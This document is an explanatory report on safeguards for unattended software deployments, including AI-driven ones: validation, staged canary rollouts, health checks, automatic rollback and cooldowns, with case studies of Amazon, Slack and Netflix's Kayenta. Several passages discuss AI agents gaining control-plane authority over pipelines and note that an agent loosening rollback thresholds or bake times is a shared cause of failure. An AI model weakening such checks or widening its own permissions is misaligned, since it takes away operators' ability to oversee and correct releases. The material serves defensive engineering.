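# Safeguards for unattended, AI-driven deployments: validation, health checks, automatic rollback and cooldown periods

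## What an unattended deployment is, and how its safeguards fit together

A deployment puts a software change into live use, where customers or other systems depend on it. The change may be new code, a new configuration setting or a new version of an AI model. In an unattended deployment, no person is watching who could stop or reverse the change as it takes effect. Somebody may approve it beforehand or read the log afterwards, but automatic rules determine what happens during the release.

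An unattended deployment relies on four kinds of safeguard in place of a person: validation before the release, health checks after it, automatic rollback to an earlier version, and cooldowns, which force a wait between changes. Large internet companies were using all four before AI systems could write much useful code, and most of the well-documented outages in which these safeguards failed were not caused by AI. Those outages are still relevant to AI-driven deployment because changes made by AI go through the same deployment systems.

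### One change, from writing to full release

Suppose an online shop runs on a thousand servers, and the code that calculates its delivery charges needs a small change. A programmer or an AI coding agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps) edits a few lines and opens a pull request, a formal proposal to merge the edit into the shop's code.

Validation comes first and covers any check a change must pass before it reaches live users. A format check confirms that other programs can read the edited files. Tests run the new code on prepared cases, such as a two-kilogram parcel to Lyon, and compare the results with the right answers. A trial environment, a copy of the shop without customers, shows whether the new version starts up and works with the rest of the system. A reviewer, human or automated, may also read the edit. These checks find only the faults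 that somebody thought to look for or that the trial copy can reproduce. If nobody wrote a test for a parcel to an island with a free-delivery voucher, a mistake in that case gets through.

The pipeline, the chain of programs that tests and releases changes, then installs the new version on ten of the thousand servers. These ten are the canary, a small first group whose behaviour the pipeline can compare with the rest. A staged rollout then extends the new version in steps, perhaps to 10% of servers, then half, then all. The health checks run during the bake time, a wait between steps. A long bake time, like those in Amazon's release pipeline, gives faults that develop slowly time to appear, but it delays every good change by the same amount.

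A health check automatically tests whether the system is working properly after a change goes live. For the shop, it might compare the error rate and response time on the ten canary servers with those on the other 990 over the same minutes, so that a busy evening affects both groups alike. If the canary servers perform worse by a set margin, the pipeline starts an automatic rollback, which reinstalls the last known good version. But this check may miss a fault in delivery charges, because pages can still load quickly and orders go through without errors, even though the price is wrong. Detecting that fault would require a check on a business measure, such as the average delivery charge per order.

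Rollback restores the old program but changes nothing else. If the new version has changed the format of stored orders, the old version may be unable to read them. Rollback also doesn't undo irreversible actions, such as taking payments, sending e-mails and deleting records. It may also fail to remove latent defects, which are faults already in live use that do no harm until particular conditions occur. If the first customer uses that island voucher in December, six weeks after the release, every server will already be running the faulty code, other changes will have been built on it, and the stored "last known good" version will contain the fault too.

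### Four meanings of "AI-driven"

In the simplest sense of "AI-driven," AI writes the change, and the pipeline after that point can stay the same. This introduces a new weakness because the same model may write both the code and its tests. If it has misread the task, both may contain the same error.

"AI-driven" can also mean that AI decides on the release or carries it out. In *From Assistance to Agency*, Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026) distinguish two kinds of authority that an agent might have over a pipeline. Data-plane authority covers work inside a single run, such as writing a patch or repeating a test. Control-plane authority covers the rules of the pipeline itself, including approval gates and the thresholds that trigger a rollback. As of May 2026, none of the research prototypes and publicly documented products they examined let an agent change those rules without human approval,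 though their evidence comes partly from vendors' own documentation. They expect pressure on the boundary between the two kinds of authority, because each small extension of an agent's permissions can look reasonable on its own.

*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) describes a design in which an agent reads the canary's measurements and proposes to promote the change, pause it, roll it back or send it less traffic. A separate program with fixed rules then allows the action, refuses it or requests a person's approval. The agent gains autonomy in four tiers. At the lowest it only recommends actions, at the third it may roll back a canary that carries up to 20% of traffic, and at the highest it may promote changes to full release. The paper's results are partly simulated, so the design is a proposal with little evidence of how well it performs. When the agent's confidence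 is low, the sample code requests human approval before checking whether the canary has broken a hard limit. If nobody is there to respond overnight, a bad canary could keep serving customers until morning.

A deployment can also update the AI itself, as when a company replaces the model behind a chatbot or rewrites the model's standing instructions. Counting errors then helps much less, because a worse answer can arrive as quickly and be as well formatted as a better one.

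Finally, AI can increase the number of changes, so even changes written entirely by people compete with many more others for reviewers and testing machines. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the growth in merged changes led Spotify to revise its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity.

### How many changes AI makes

The broadest count comes from GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. According to GitHub figures reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), 110 million pull requests began with an AI agent's draft in September 2026. That was more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. GitHub recognises only agents that leave a detectable trace, so the share is a minimum, as Rojas (2026) points out in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull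 requests*. A separate tracker, *Agent Trends*, found agents' marks on 21% of the public pull requests it sampled up to the end of October, whereas GitHub's totals generally include private code. Neither count measures how many of the changes went live or how good they were.

The most detailed evidence from inside one company is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1 times, and by the end AI wrote about 90% of it, but the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The firm made up the difference mostly with automated review, and the share of pull requests reviewed by any human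 fell from 89% to 68%.

Quality did not visibly collapse, as the share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes meant to undo an earlier one, fell slightly. This offers only limited reassurance, because reverts per developer still rose, though more slowly than pull requests overall, and the measure misses any defect or incident that people handled in another way. He and colleagues also treat their estimates as an upper bound on what a typical company would gain, since this one had unlimited budgets for AI tools.

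Vendor data point the other way. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, cites March 2026 figures from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams. Across 22,000 developers, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. Faros has a commercial interest in alarming figures, and teams that use AI heavily may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, Faros counted incidents, which He and colleagues could not. Both sources show that AI raises the number of changes, but it remains unsettled whether AI raises the *share* of changes that are bad.

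Human review of code has become thinner across many firms. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with it. For both kinds, reviewers were leaving less than half as many comments per line by June 2026 as in early 2024.

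In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimated that AI tools, including autonomous agents, raised commits (recorded edits) by 180% but releases by only 30%. They attribute the gap to the human work that follows writing the code. Their data exclude enterprise and internal software, where the ratio may differ. If they are right about the cause, human review and release work have been slowing releases, and a company that automates both removes that constraint.

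### What several checks catch together

Defence in depth means putting several imperfect safeguards in a row, so that a fault has to get past all of them. Suppose, for illustration, validation misses 30% of bad changes, a health check on the canary misses 20%, and another health check during the wider rollout misses 30%. Of 1,000 bad changes, 300 pass validation, 60 of those pass the canary, and 18 pass the last check, so the total miss rate is 1.8%.

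Multiplying like this is correct only if the checks are independent, so that a change that slipped past validation is no more likely than any other to slip past the canary. Often it is more likely. The programmer who forgot the island voucher when writing tests probably did not set up a health check for it either. Two health checks may also read the same monitoring data, so neither can detect problems when the data stop. Engineers call a single fault that defeats several safeguards a common-cause failure. This happened in outages of Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's DynamoDB.

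Let *c* be the share of bad changes that defeat all the checks for a shared reason, and let *m₁*, *m₂* and *m₃* be the miss rates for the remainder. Then:

total miss rate = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *m₁* × *m₂* × *m₃*

With *c* at 5%, 50 of the 1,000 bad changes get past all three checks. The checks act independently on the other 950 and miss about 17 of them. In total, about 67 bad changes get through, or 6.7%, which is nearly four times the first answer.

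A fourth independent check that also misses 30% lowers this only to 5.5%, and no number of further checks can bring it below 5%. Halving *c* instead lowers it to 4.3%. The shared part is also easy to overlook. An engineer who measured each check separately would find miss rates of 33.5%, 24% and 33.5%, because every check misses the 50 hard cases. Multiplying those rates gives 2.7%, less than half the true rate.

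The floor matters more as a firm makes more changes. If a firm triples its changes, as the firm studied by He and colleagues did, and the share of bad ones stays constant, three times as many bad changes escape. To return to the old number, the firm would have to cut its miss rate from 6.7% to about 2.2%. Adding independent checks cannot achieve that while *c* is 5%. The firm has to remove shared causes, for instance by having one person or model write the code and another write the tests. Control-plane authority is also the more dangerous kind to hand over, because an agent that can loosen the thresholds of several checks at once is itself a possible shared cause.

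### What staging and rollback can limit

Two of the three checks in this example act only when the change is already live. With *c* at 5%, validation lets 335 of the 1,000 bad changes through to users. The health checks later catch 268 of them, and by then each has had some time to do damage. Staging and rollback do not prevent that damage. They keep it small, in a way that a rough formula captures:

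harm ≈ share of users exposed × time to detect and reverse the change

Suppose the shop has a million customers connected, a bad change locks out everyone it reaches, and detection and rollback take 15 minutes. If the change goes first to a 1% canary, 10,000 people lose 15 minutes each, or 150,000 customer-minutes in all. If it goes to everyone at once, the loss is 15 million customer-minutes. A company that releases to everyone at once would have to detect and reverse the fault within nine seconds to do as little harm as the canary release. When a fault goes undetected through several stages, the total harm is the sum of the harm at each stage.

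The two terms depend on each other, which takes away much of the canary's advantage for rare faults. Suppose the shop takes 1,000 orders an hour, the fault spoils one order in 200, and the health check fails after five spoiled orders. If every server runs the new version, the check fails after about an hour. On a 1% canary it takes about a hundred hours, and five orders are spoiled either way. The small canary still reduces the number of orders spoiled during the rollback, but few companies would hold a change for four days for that, so in practice the rollout moves on and the fault is detected at a later stage. The formula also understates the harm from irreversible actions, such as wrong payments, because a rollback does not undo them.

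Cooldowns affect both terms. Bake time, the cooldown between stages, keeps the exposed share small until the health checks have gathered evidence. A cooldown after a failure blocks new attempts for a set period, so that the pipeline does not repeatedly install and remove the same bad change. A rate limit caps how many changes, restarts or repairs an automatic system may make in a given time, which matters most when a faulty health check makes healthy servers look broken. A dependency cooldown delays the adoption of a new version of outside software for some days after its publication, in the hope that somebody else finds any faults first. Because all these waits also delay urgent repairs, most pipelines need an emergency route around them, which a bad change can also take.

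## Amazon's release pipeline: deployments that nobody watches

In June 2020, Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), published one of the most detailed public accounts of an unattended pipeline, *Automating safe, hands-off deployments*. AWS (2021) reprinted it in full in comments to NIST, the US standards agency, on software supply chain security. Liguori usually forgets about a change after merging it and starts the next task, while the pipeline takes four or five business days to release it to customers worldwide. The article describes how a typical AWS team sets up its pipeline but gives no figures on how many bad changes get through, so it is better evidence of the design than of its results.

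### From review to the last test environment

Every change starts with a code review, in which a member of the team that owns the service must approve it before it enters the main copy of the code. The pipeline blocks any change without that approval. The review is the last step at which an engineer reads the change and decides whether it should go live, and everything after it is automatic.

Reviewers judge whether the code is correct and whether the pipeline can release it safely. Some teams add a checklist to every review. With the sample Liguori provides, reviewers check whether the author wrote new tests, whether existing monitoring covers the change, whether everything the change depends on is already live, and whether the team can easily roll it back. The later safeguards rely on these answers, so a careless review can cause a common-cause failure. If a reviewer wrongly accepts that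 existing monitoring covers a new feature, no health check will measure that feature, and a fault in it can pass the canary and every later stage.

After the merge, the pipeline compiles the code and runs unit tests, which test small pieces of it against simulated versions of other services. It then installs the result in a series of test environments called alpha, beta and gamma. In alpha and beta, integration tests call the running service as a customer would, sometimes with invalid input to confirm that the service rejects it. Some teams also generate large numbers of unusual inputs to send to the service, or briefly test it under heavy load.

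Gamma is a rehearsal of the release. It resembles the live system as closely as possible, with the same deployment settings and alarms, and runs in several parts of the world. The pipeline first puts the new version on one gamma machine and leaves the old version on the others for 30 minutes or an hour. This can reveal whether the new version writes data that the old one cannot read. In gamma, a team's services call one another's test versions, so a change may work only because another service has a matching change that is not yet live. To catch this, some teams add an environment called zeta, where each service calls only live versions of the others.

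A typical service has separate pipelines for application code, configuration settings, operating-system patches, infrastructure and operators' tools, all with the same kind of staging and automatic rollback. Liguori applies these safeguards beyond application code because a bad setting can hurt customers as much as bad code can. Because the pipelines are separate, a failing test in the application code does not hold up an operating-system patch.

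### One box, then waves

AWS divides its service into Regions, which are geographic areas, and each Region into several Availability Zones, which are separate groups of data centres. In 2020 it had 24 Regions and 76 zones. Updating them one by one would carry the least risk of a broad failure, but a single change could take weeks. Teams therefore group Regions into waves of increasing size. Liguori's sample pipeline has five:

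| Stage | Where the new version goes | Minimum bake time afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, at the start of each wave | One machine, or a small share of requests | 1 hour |
| Wave 1 | One Region with few requests | 12 hours |
| Wave 2 | One Region with many requests | 2–4 hours |
| Wave 3 | Three Regions | 2–4 hours |
| Wave 4 | Up to 12 Regions | 2–4 hours |
| Wave 5 | The remaining Regions | 2–4 hours |

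Amazon calls a canary deployment a "one-box" and uses "canary" for scripted requests that imitate customers around the clock. The single box typically serves at most 10% of the requests in its Region or zone. Suppose the first Region handles 1% of a service's requests, spread evenly over three zones. A one-box stage in one of those zones then exposes at most one in 3,000 of the service's requests to the new version.

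Amazon deploys first to a Region with little traffic to limit the harm from a bad change, but fewer faults show up there. It then deploys to a busy Region, where customers are likely to use all the new code. The minimum waits total 25 to 33 hours. Amazon also adds bake time within each wave and restricts deployments to working hours, so the rollout takes four or five business days, or longer for larger or more critical services.

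After the one-box stage, most teams replace at most 33% of a Region's machines at once and continue only as the new ones pass their health checks. AWS services have enough spare capacity to survive the loss of a zone, so the other two-thirds can handle the load. Some teams deploy to 5% of machines at a time but roll back 33% at a time, so a full rollback takes about three batches instead of twenty.

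Within each Region, a wave updates only one zone, or one even smaller internal division, at a time. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who once wrote the company's internal guidance on the subject, explains why this matters in *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety*, an essay that gives his personal view. A machine that is down for one month a year is available about 92% of the time. Two such machines, either of which can do the work alone, are available 99.3% of the time if they fail independently, but only 92% if they always fail together. Customers pay for spare machines in separate zones on the assumption that zones fail independently, and a deployment that reaches every zone at once makes that assumption false.

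### Alarms that start a rollback

During a deployment, the pipeline monitors a combined alarm. Liguori's example for a single service goes off if any of nine conditions is met: too many failed requests; slow responses at the median, 90th percentile or 99th percentile; heavy use of processor, memory or disk; too many errors in the logs; or failing health checks on individual machines. A larger alarm combines the alarms for all the team's services with the results of the scripted requests. If any part of it goes off, the deployment system rolls back all of the team's deployments in progress in that Region.

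This rule triggers a rollback without establishing which change caused the trouble, or whether any of them did. That saves time but makes some rollbacks unnecessary. The harm is usually only a delay, but it grows with the number of changes because each alarm then rolls back more harmless ones.

The one-box stage needs its own alarms. If the box serves 10% of requests and fails on 5% of them, the failure rate for the whole zone rises by half a percentage point, which may not reach the general threshold. The rise is five points when measured on the box's requests alone. These alarms use fixed limits, which are simpler than the statistical comparisons that companies such as Netflix run between the canary and the old version. The deployment system also reacts to sudden changes in standard measurements, such as the number of requests dropping to zero. An error threshold could miss that failure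 because a service that receives no requests has no failed ones.

None of the nine conditions would catch the online shop's wrong delivery charge. The error would pass through all five waves unless a scripted request happened to place that kind of order and check the price.

Amazon makes sure that someone is available to respond during these deployments, even though nobody watches them. The alarm that starts the rollback also pages the on-call engineer, who often finds the rollback already under way. Some failures need manual repair afterwards, so pipelines don't start deployments at night, at weekends or on office holidays, and many teams also exclude Fridays and late afternoons. A pipeline also blocks new deployments while the team's own alarm is active, and it can do the same during a large outage elsewhere in the company. Developers can override the block to release a repair.

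The time limits make changes pile up while the window is closed. The changes then go out together, so the batch is more likely to contain a bad one. Coding agents that work through the weekend would make the batch larger.

For urgent repairs, teams can shorten the bake times, with closer human oversight instead. The change still passes through every stage, but the organisation's Principal Engineers, among its most experienced, must scrutinise it first. The team also keeps other changes out of the pipeline and watches the deployment.

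### What a wait can reveal

Brooker points out that a wait between steps helps only if the fault appears before the wait ends and someone or something is looking for it. Roughly:

share of faults caught = share that appear during the wait × share of those that a check can detect

Suppose 60% of the faults in a stage would appear within 12 hours, and the health checks can detect 70% of those. A 12-hour wait then catches 42% of the faults. If 70% of the faults would appear within 24 hours, a 24-hour wait with the same health checks catches 49%. Keeping the 12-hour wait and adding measurements so that the health checks detect 90% of the faults that appear catches 54%, without further delaying good changes.

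Elapsed time is also a poor measure of how well new code has been tested, because most faults appear only when somebody uses the software. If no customer uses the code for 12 hours, the wait has not tested it. Amazon's pipelines therefore also wait for a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function. That is enough to reveal a common fault but can easily miss a rare one. If a fault spoils one request in 200, there is a 61% chance that all 100 requests succeed. Brooker adds that customers' habits vary with the season, so a team that counts requests has to know in advance which kinds to count, and it may not.

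Some faults take longer to appear than any company is willing to wait. Brooker gives the example of Roblox, a games company where a long outage began with a latent design problem. The shop's voucher fault is similar, and even a six-week bake time would not catch it if no health check measured delivery charges.

### When the old version can no longer run

A pipeline may detect a fault in time and still be unable to return to the old version. Rollback does not undo irreversible actions, and Brooker adds that it may not repair half-finished work or queued requests. Data that the new version wrote correctly can also block a rollback. In a companion article for AWS, the engineer Sandeep Pokkunuri reports that the most common obstacle to a rollback is a change in how programs store or exchange data. For example, if the new version compresses the files it saves, the old version cannot read them.

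A staged rollout can cause this problem earlier, because both versions run side by side for hours or days. Pokkunuri describes two servers that signal each other every five seconds to show that they are still working. An engineer changes the interval to ten seconds in the new version. Servers running the old version receive no signal for more than five seconds, treat their partners as failed and close the connection. Each version works properly alone, but running them together causes the failure during both deployment and rollback.

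Amazon's remedy is to split such a change into two deployments. In Pokkunuri's main example, a service stores its data in XML, a text format, and the team wants to change to JSON, another text format. If some servers start writing JSON immediately, the others cannot read what they write. The team therefore first gives every server the ability to read JSON, and only afterwards lets any server write it:

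| Version | Can read | Writes | Safe rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1, the original | XML | XML | |
| V2, the "Prepare" phase | XML and JSON | XML | To V1, because no JSON data exists yet |
| V3, the "Activate" phase | XML and JSON | JSON | To V2, which can read both formats, but not to V1 |

Rolling back one phase is safe, but rolling back both is not, because V1 would fail on any record already written in JSON. The team therefore usually waits a few days after the Prepare phase, until it is confident that it will not need V1 again. It also confirms that every server has V2, because many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy, and a server that missed the Prepare phase would fail during the Activate phase. Even after the Activate phase, servers must still be able to read XML until the team has rewritten all the old records in JSON. The same method solves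 the problem of the signals. The team first updates all servers to tolerate a ten-second gap, and then updates them to leave one.

These waits protect automatic rollback in particular. Suppose V2 contains a slow fault, such as a memory leak, and the team releases V3 a day later. When the alarm goes off, the system rolls back to V2, which has the same fault, and V1 is no longer available. An AI agent that writes both versions in an afternoon could easily cause this. Liguori's pipeline lets the next set of changes enter the first wave as soon as the previous set has moved on, so it would not enforce a gap of several days unless somebody configured one.

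Subtle incompatibilities are hard to find by reading code, so Amazon tests for them. In an upgrade-downgrade test, the team installs the new version on about half of a realistic test system, then on all of it, and then rolls it back in the same steps, with constant traffic throughout. Each stage lasts long enough for every function and scheduled job to run at least once. Pokkunuri describes two earlier test systems in which such problems went undetected. One had a single server per service and the other updated all its servers at once, so the old and new versions never ran together in either system.

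### When AI writes or reviews the change

Liguori's pipeline requires a team member's approval, but it cannot measure how carefully that person read the change. An approval without comment is enough to satisfy a rule like Amazon's. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at around 50%. Over the same period, the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

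Developers elsewhere describe a similar decline. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, some of whom were asked how review had changed since AI-assisted coding arrived. Reviews that were less thorough than the reviewer wanted had become more common according to 47% and less common according to 19%. For authors who could not explain their own changes, the figures were 49% and 26%. These are impressions, and each comparison rests on only about 240 to 320 answers. Authors' poor understanding of their changes matters for Amazon's checklist, because an author who does not understand a change can hardly say whether the team can roll it back. Developers who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up with the volume, although most thought AI made their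 reviews faster and better.

An AI reviewer can catch some faults that tests miss. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written patches for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, but stricter tests and a later recheck classed 55 of them as wrong. The best combination, the Opus model at its highest tested effort setting, approved 45% of the wrong patches and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. If one patch in six is wrong, then out of 1,000 patches this reviewer would approve 76 of the 167 wrong ones and reject about 48 correct ones.

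The real miss rate may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checks. Two of the three authors work for a company whose product includes an AI review step, though the result does not favour that product. If the figures are roughly right, an AI reviewer is useful as an extra filter but is a weak replacement for the only human decision in the pipeline.

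The figures also don't show whether an AI reviewer misses the same faults as the AI that wrote the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that it does when both models come from one family, because they share training data and therefore blind spots. This is still a hypothesis, and the evidence is mixed. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), reviewing its own drafts helped OpenAI's Codex, but Claude had little to gain, possibly because it had already checked its work more thoroughly while writing. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes an experiment that could settle the question. Researchers would plant known defects in realistic changes, then compare how many a reviewer finds when it is the same model as the author, a related one or an independent one.

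Tests can do part of the reviewer's job. An upgrade-downgrade test covers the checklist's question about rollback by deploying the change and then rolling it back, whoever wrote the code. Judging whether a change does what its users need, or whether the health checks measure the right thing, is much harder to automate.

Another weak point in Amazon's pipelines is that teams define them in code. One shared definition can set the Regions in each wave and the length of every bake time for all of a team's pipelines. An agent with permission to edit that definition would have control-plane authority, as Barnes and colleagues use the term. A single wrong edit could shorten the waits for every service the team runs.

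Amazon has had at least one incident in which AI influenced a change without writing it. In March 2026 the company reviewed several outages of its retail website. Amazon says that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also says that none involved AI-written code, that AWS was unaffected, and that the underlying problem was a system that let one engineering team's error spread too far. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites reports of internal documents that give AI a larger role in the outages. In one document, a senior vice president wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a reported rule that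 senior engineers must sign off AI-assisted changes by less senior colleagues. Amazon denies that the rule exists. Even by Amazon's account, human involvement did not stop the bad advice from taking effect, because the engineer trusted it.

### AWS's advice for releasing AI agents

AWS has since published guidance for customers who build and release their own AI agents. It keeps the staged pipeline and adds an evaluation of the agent's behaviour before release. AWS's *Agent lifecycle and deployment processes* warns that conventional tests would never catch some faults in an agent's instructions or its use of tools. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment* advises teams to measure how often the agent completes its task, states falsehoods and chooses the right tool, and to block any version that misses a set threshold. Because loose thresholds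 let bad versions through and tight ones block good versions, AWS suggests starting from the current version's results and tightening the limits over time. A further stage scans for security weaknesses, including excessive permissions and instructions that an attacker could hide in the agent's input.

AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* applies the same care to an agent's prompts (its written instructions). It warns that changing a prompt can be risky even when no code changes, because a few new sentences can alter an agent's behaviour completely. A new version should start with 5–10% of traffic. If its quality falls below a threshold, an automatic rollback should restore the earlier behaviour within five minutes. Teams should rehearse this rollback every quarter.

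In Liguori's article, the system rolls back to whatever version it ran before. Under the newer guidance, teams designate a last known good version and roll back to that instead. The difference matters more when changes arrive quickly, because the previous version may be only an hour old and still unproven.

AWS recommends requiring approval in some cases. The *Conclusion* to its agent guidance proposes that agents take low-risk actions alone, notify somebody of medium-risk ones and obtain explicit approval for high-risk ones. Its general release guidance, *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies*, begins the production rollout with an approval step, whereas Liguori's pipeline has none after code review.

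All of this is advice to customers, much of it built around AWS products, and it comes without results from teams that have followed it. The five-minute target covers only the time needed to restore the old behaviour, not the time needed to detect a problem. A slow or failing server sets off an alarm within minutes, but if an agent starts giving slightly worse answers, it may take many conversations to distinguish the decline from ordinary variation, and those accumulate slowly at 5% of traffic.

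## Slack, Netflix and Microsoft: software that decides whether a release is healthy

Amazon's alarms mostly use fixed limits, such as a maximum share of failed requests. A good limit is hard to choose for a busy service, because some errors always occur and their normal number changes with the hour, the season and the software itself. An engineer watching a dashboard during a release usually looks instead for a line that jumps when the new version arrives. Slack, Netflix and Microsoft have each built programs that automate this judgement. When the program evaluates a canary, engineers call the process automated canary analysis.

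Two measures describe how well such a program works. Precision is the share of the releases it flags that are actually bad. Recall is the share of bad releases that it flags. A program that flagged every release would have perfect recall but very poor precision.

### Slack: comparing a release with the last three hours

Most of Slack, the workplace messaging service, runs as one large program. *The Scary Thing About Automating Deploys* describes how Slack releases at least 150 changes to it on a normal day, in 30 to 40 deployments. Developers used to take two-hour shifts as "Deploy Commanders", watching dashboards and running manual tests. Hundreds of them shared the rota, so each might do the job only every few months, and many told the release team they did not feel confident making the decisions. The team spent three months building a program called ReleaseBot, then ran it alongside the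 human commanders for another three. ReleaseBot found problems faster and more consistently than they did, so Slack let it run the deployments alone, day and night. The article gives no figures for that comparison and does not report ReleaseBot's precision or recall.

ReleaseBot's main tool is the z score, which measures how unusual a reading is:

z = (latest reading − mean of the last three hours) / standard deviation over the same three hours

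The standard deviation measures how widely readings normally scatter around their mean. In Slack's example, a metric alternates between 1 and 3 for three hours and then jumps to 5.5, which gives a z score of about 3.4. Most of the limits are 3, so ReleaseBot would stop the deployment and alert a chat channel. A fixed limit could easily miss such a small rise. Slack lowers the limit to 1.5 for error logs. It also watches for indirect signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in visits to its public status page or a fall in connected users.

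Chance alone can also produce unusual readings. If a metric followed a bell curve and ReleaseBot checked it once a minute, the metric would exceed a z score of 3 about twice a day with nothing wrong (1,440 checks × 0.00135). Slack therefore treats a jump in one metric as a reason to investigate, and a jump in several together as a reason to act before anyone knows the cause.

Slack treats fixed limits as the weakest signal and adjusts them for routine events. ReleaseBot averages the metric over the same six-hour window today, yesterday and a week ago, and uses this average as the limit if it is higher than the fixed one. It stops the deployment only if the last five readings are all above the limit. The adjusted limit keeps a weekly database job that causes a harmless burst of errors from blocking releases. However, a serious fault yesterday afternoon would also raise this afternoon's limit.

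A more basic weakness is that ReleaseBot compares two periods of time, and more than the software version may have changed between them. A surge of customers or a fault in another system can look like a bad release. At Slack's pace, the previous three hours also contain four or five earlier deployments. A series of releases that each made the service slightly slower could all pass, because each would become part of what counts as normal for the next.

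Slack's *Deploy Safety* reports later results from a programme that began in mid-2023, when the company's own changes were triggering 73% of the incidents that customers noticed. The programme aimed to detect and repair bad deployments automatically within 10 minutes, and to detect them before they reached 10% of servers. At first, the monitoring only raised alerts, and people rolled back the deployments. Hours of customer impact peaked between February and April 2024. Slack introduced automatic rollback in April, and by January 2025 those hours had fallen 90% from their peak.

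Slack credits automatic rollback with a dramatic improvement, and the timing is consistent with that. But the 90% fall is measured from the worst quarter, which makes it look larger, and many other safety projects were running at the same time. Slack also chose which medium-severity incidents to count. It has since invested in a central deployment system, inspired by ReleaseBot and Amazon's pipelines, that extends the same checks and automatic repair to other parts of the company. It also plans to add AI-based detection of unusual readings.

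### Kayenta: running the old and new versions side by side

Google and Netflix released Kayenta, a free tool for automated canary analysis, in April 2018 (SiliconANGLE, 2018). It grew out of Netflix's internal system and avoids Slack's problem by measuring both versions over the same period.

Kaul and Phillips, in *Introducing Kayenta*, describe a typical arrangement in which three new servers, the canary, run the new version and three other new servers, the baseline, run the old one. The two groups receive a small part of the live traffic, perhaps 1%. The baseline is necessary because a server that has run for weeks differs from one that has just started. For example, it has already stored frequently used data in fast memory, so a new canary could look slow beside it even with identical code. *Best practices for configuring canary*, in the documentation for Spinnaker, the release tool that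 Kayenta plugs into, advises making both groups the same size, starting them at the same time and sending them the same kind of traffic.

Kayenta then compares the groups on one metric at a time. According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, the default method is the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the readings from both groups together and checks whether the canary's tend to rank higher or lower. This works even when the readings do not follow a bell curve. Kayenta flags a metric only if it meets both of these conditions:

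- The 98% confidence interval for the difference, meaning the range of differences that fit the data, lies entirely outside a tolerance band. The band extends either side of zero by a quarter of the estimated difference.
- The difference is larger than the team has chosen to allow, such as a 20% rise in response time.

Under these rules, a canary is more likely to pass when the data is noisy. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response times rise by 23%, above the 20% limit, but the canary passes because the readings vary so much.

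The canary's score is the percentage of metrics that pass, with extra weight for any group of metrics the team considers important. Spinnaker's suggested starting point is three one-hour runs. A score below 75 in any run fails the canary immediately, and the last run must reach 95. Teams can also mark a metric as critical, so that a large enough change in it reduces the whole score to zero. The deployment continues if the canary passes and is rolled back if it fails. A result in between can go to a person for approval, which is of little use in an unattended deployment.

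A fault in the monitoring could disable the health check without stopping the release. Many systems record nothing when no errors occur, so Spinnaker recommends replacing missing error counts with zeros. If the monitoring breaks and both groups stop sending error counts, Kayenta compares two identical rows of zeros and passes the metric. Kayenta fails a canary when at least half of its metrics have no data, but metrics filled with zeros do not count towards that half.

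Netflix expected Kayenta to make thousands of judgements a day by the end of 2018. In LaunchDarkly's published talk *Performing Automated Canary Analysis Across a Diverse Set of Cloud Platforms*, a speaker said that almost everyone who used Spinnaker inside Netflix already used the company's earlier canary system. Neither the launch post nor Spinnaker's two guides give Kayenta's precision or recall. Other release tools have also adopted Kayenta, including Argo Rollouts, which can call it for its own canaries.

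### How many requests a canary needs

Whichever groups a program compares, it needs enough requests to distinguish a real change from luck. Let *p₁* be the old version's error rate and *p₂* the higher rate that the check should detect. The number of requests needed in each group is roughly:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here *z_α* sets how often a sound release may cause a false alarm, and *z_β* sets how often the check must detect a real rise. For a one-sided test with 5% false alarms, *z_α* is 1.645. For 80% power, meaning that the check detects the rise four times in five, *z_β* is 0.842. If errors double from 0.1% to 0.2%:

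n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 18,500 requests in each group

The difference between the rates appears squared in the denominator, so small rises take far more traffic to detect. The last column below is calculated for a canary that receives ten requests a second, or 1% of the traffic of a service that handles a thousand requests a second.

| Error rate rises from 0.1% to | Requests needed in each group | Time needed |
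|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 830 | under 2 minutes |
| 0.2% | about 18,500 | 31 minutes |
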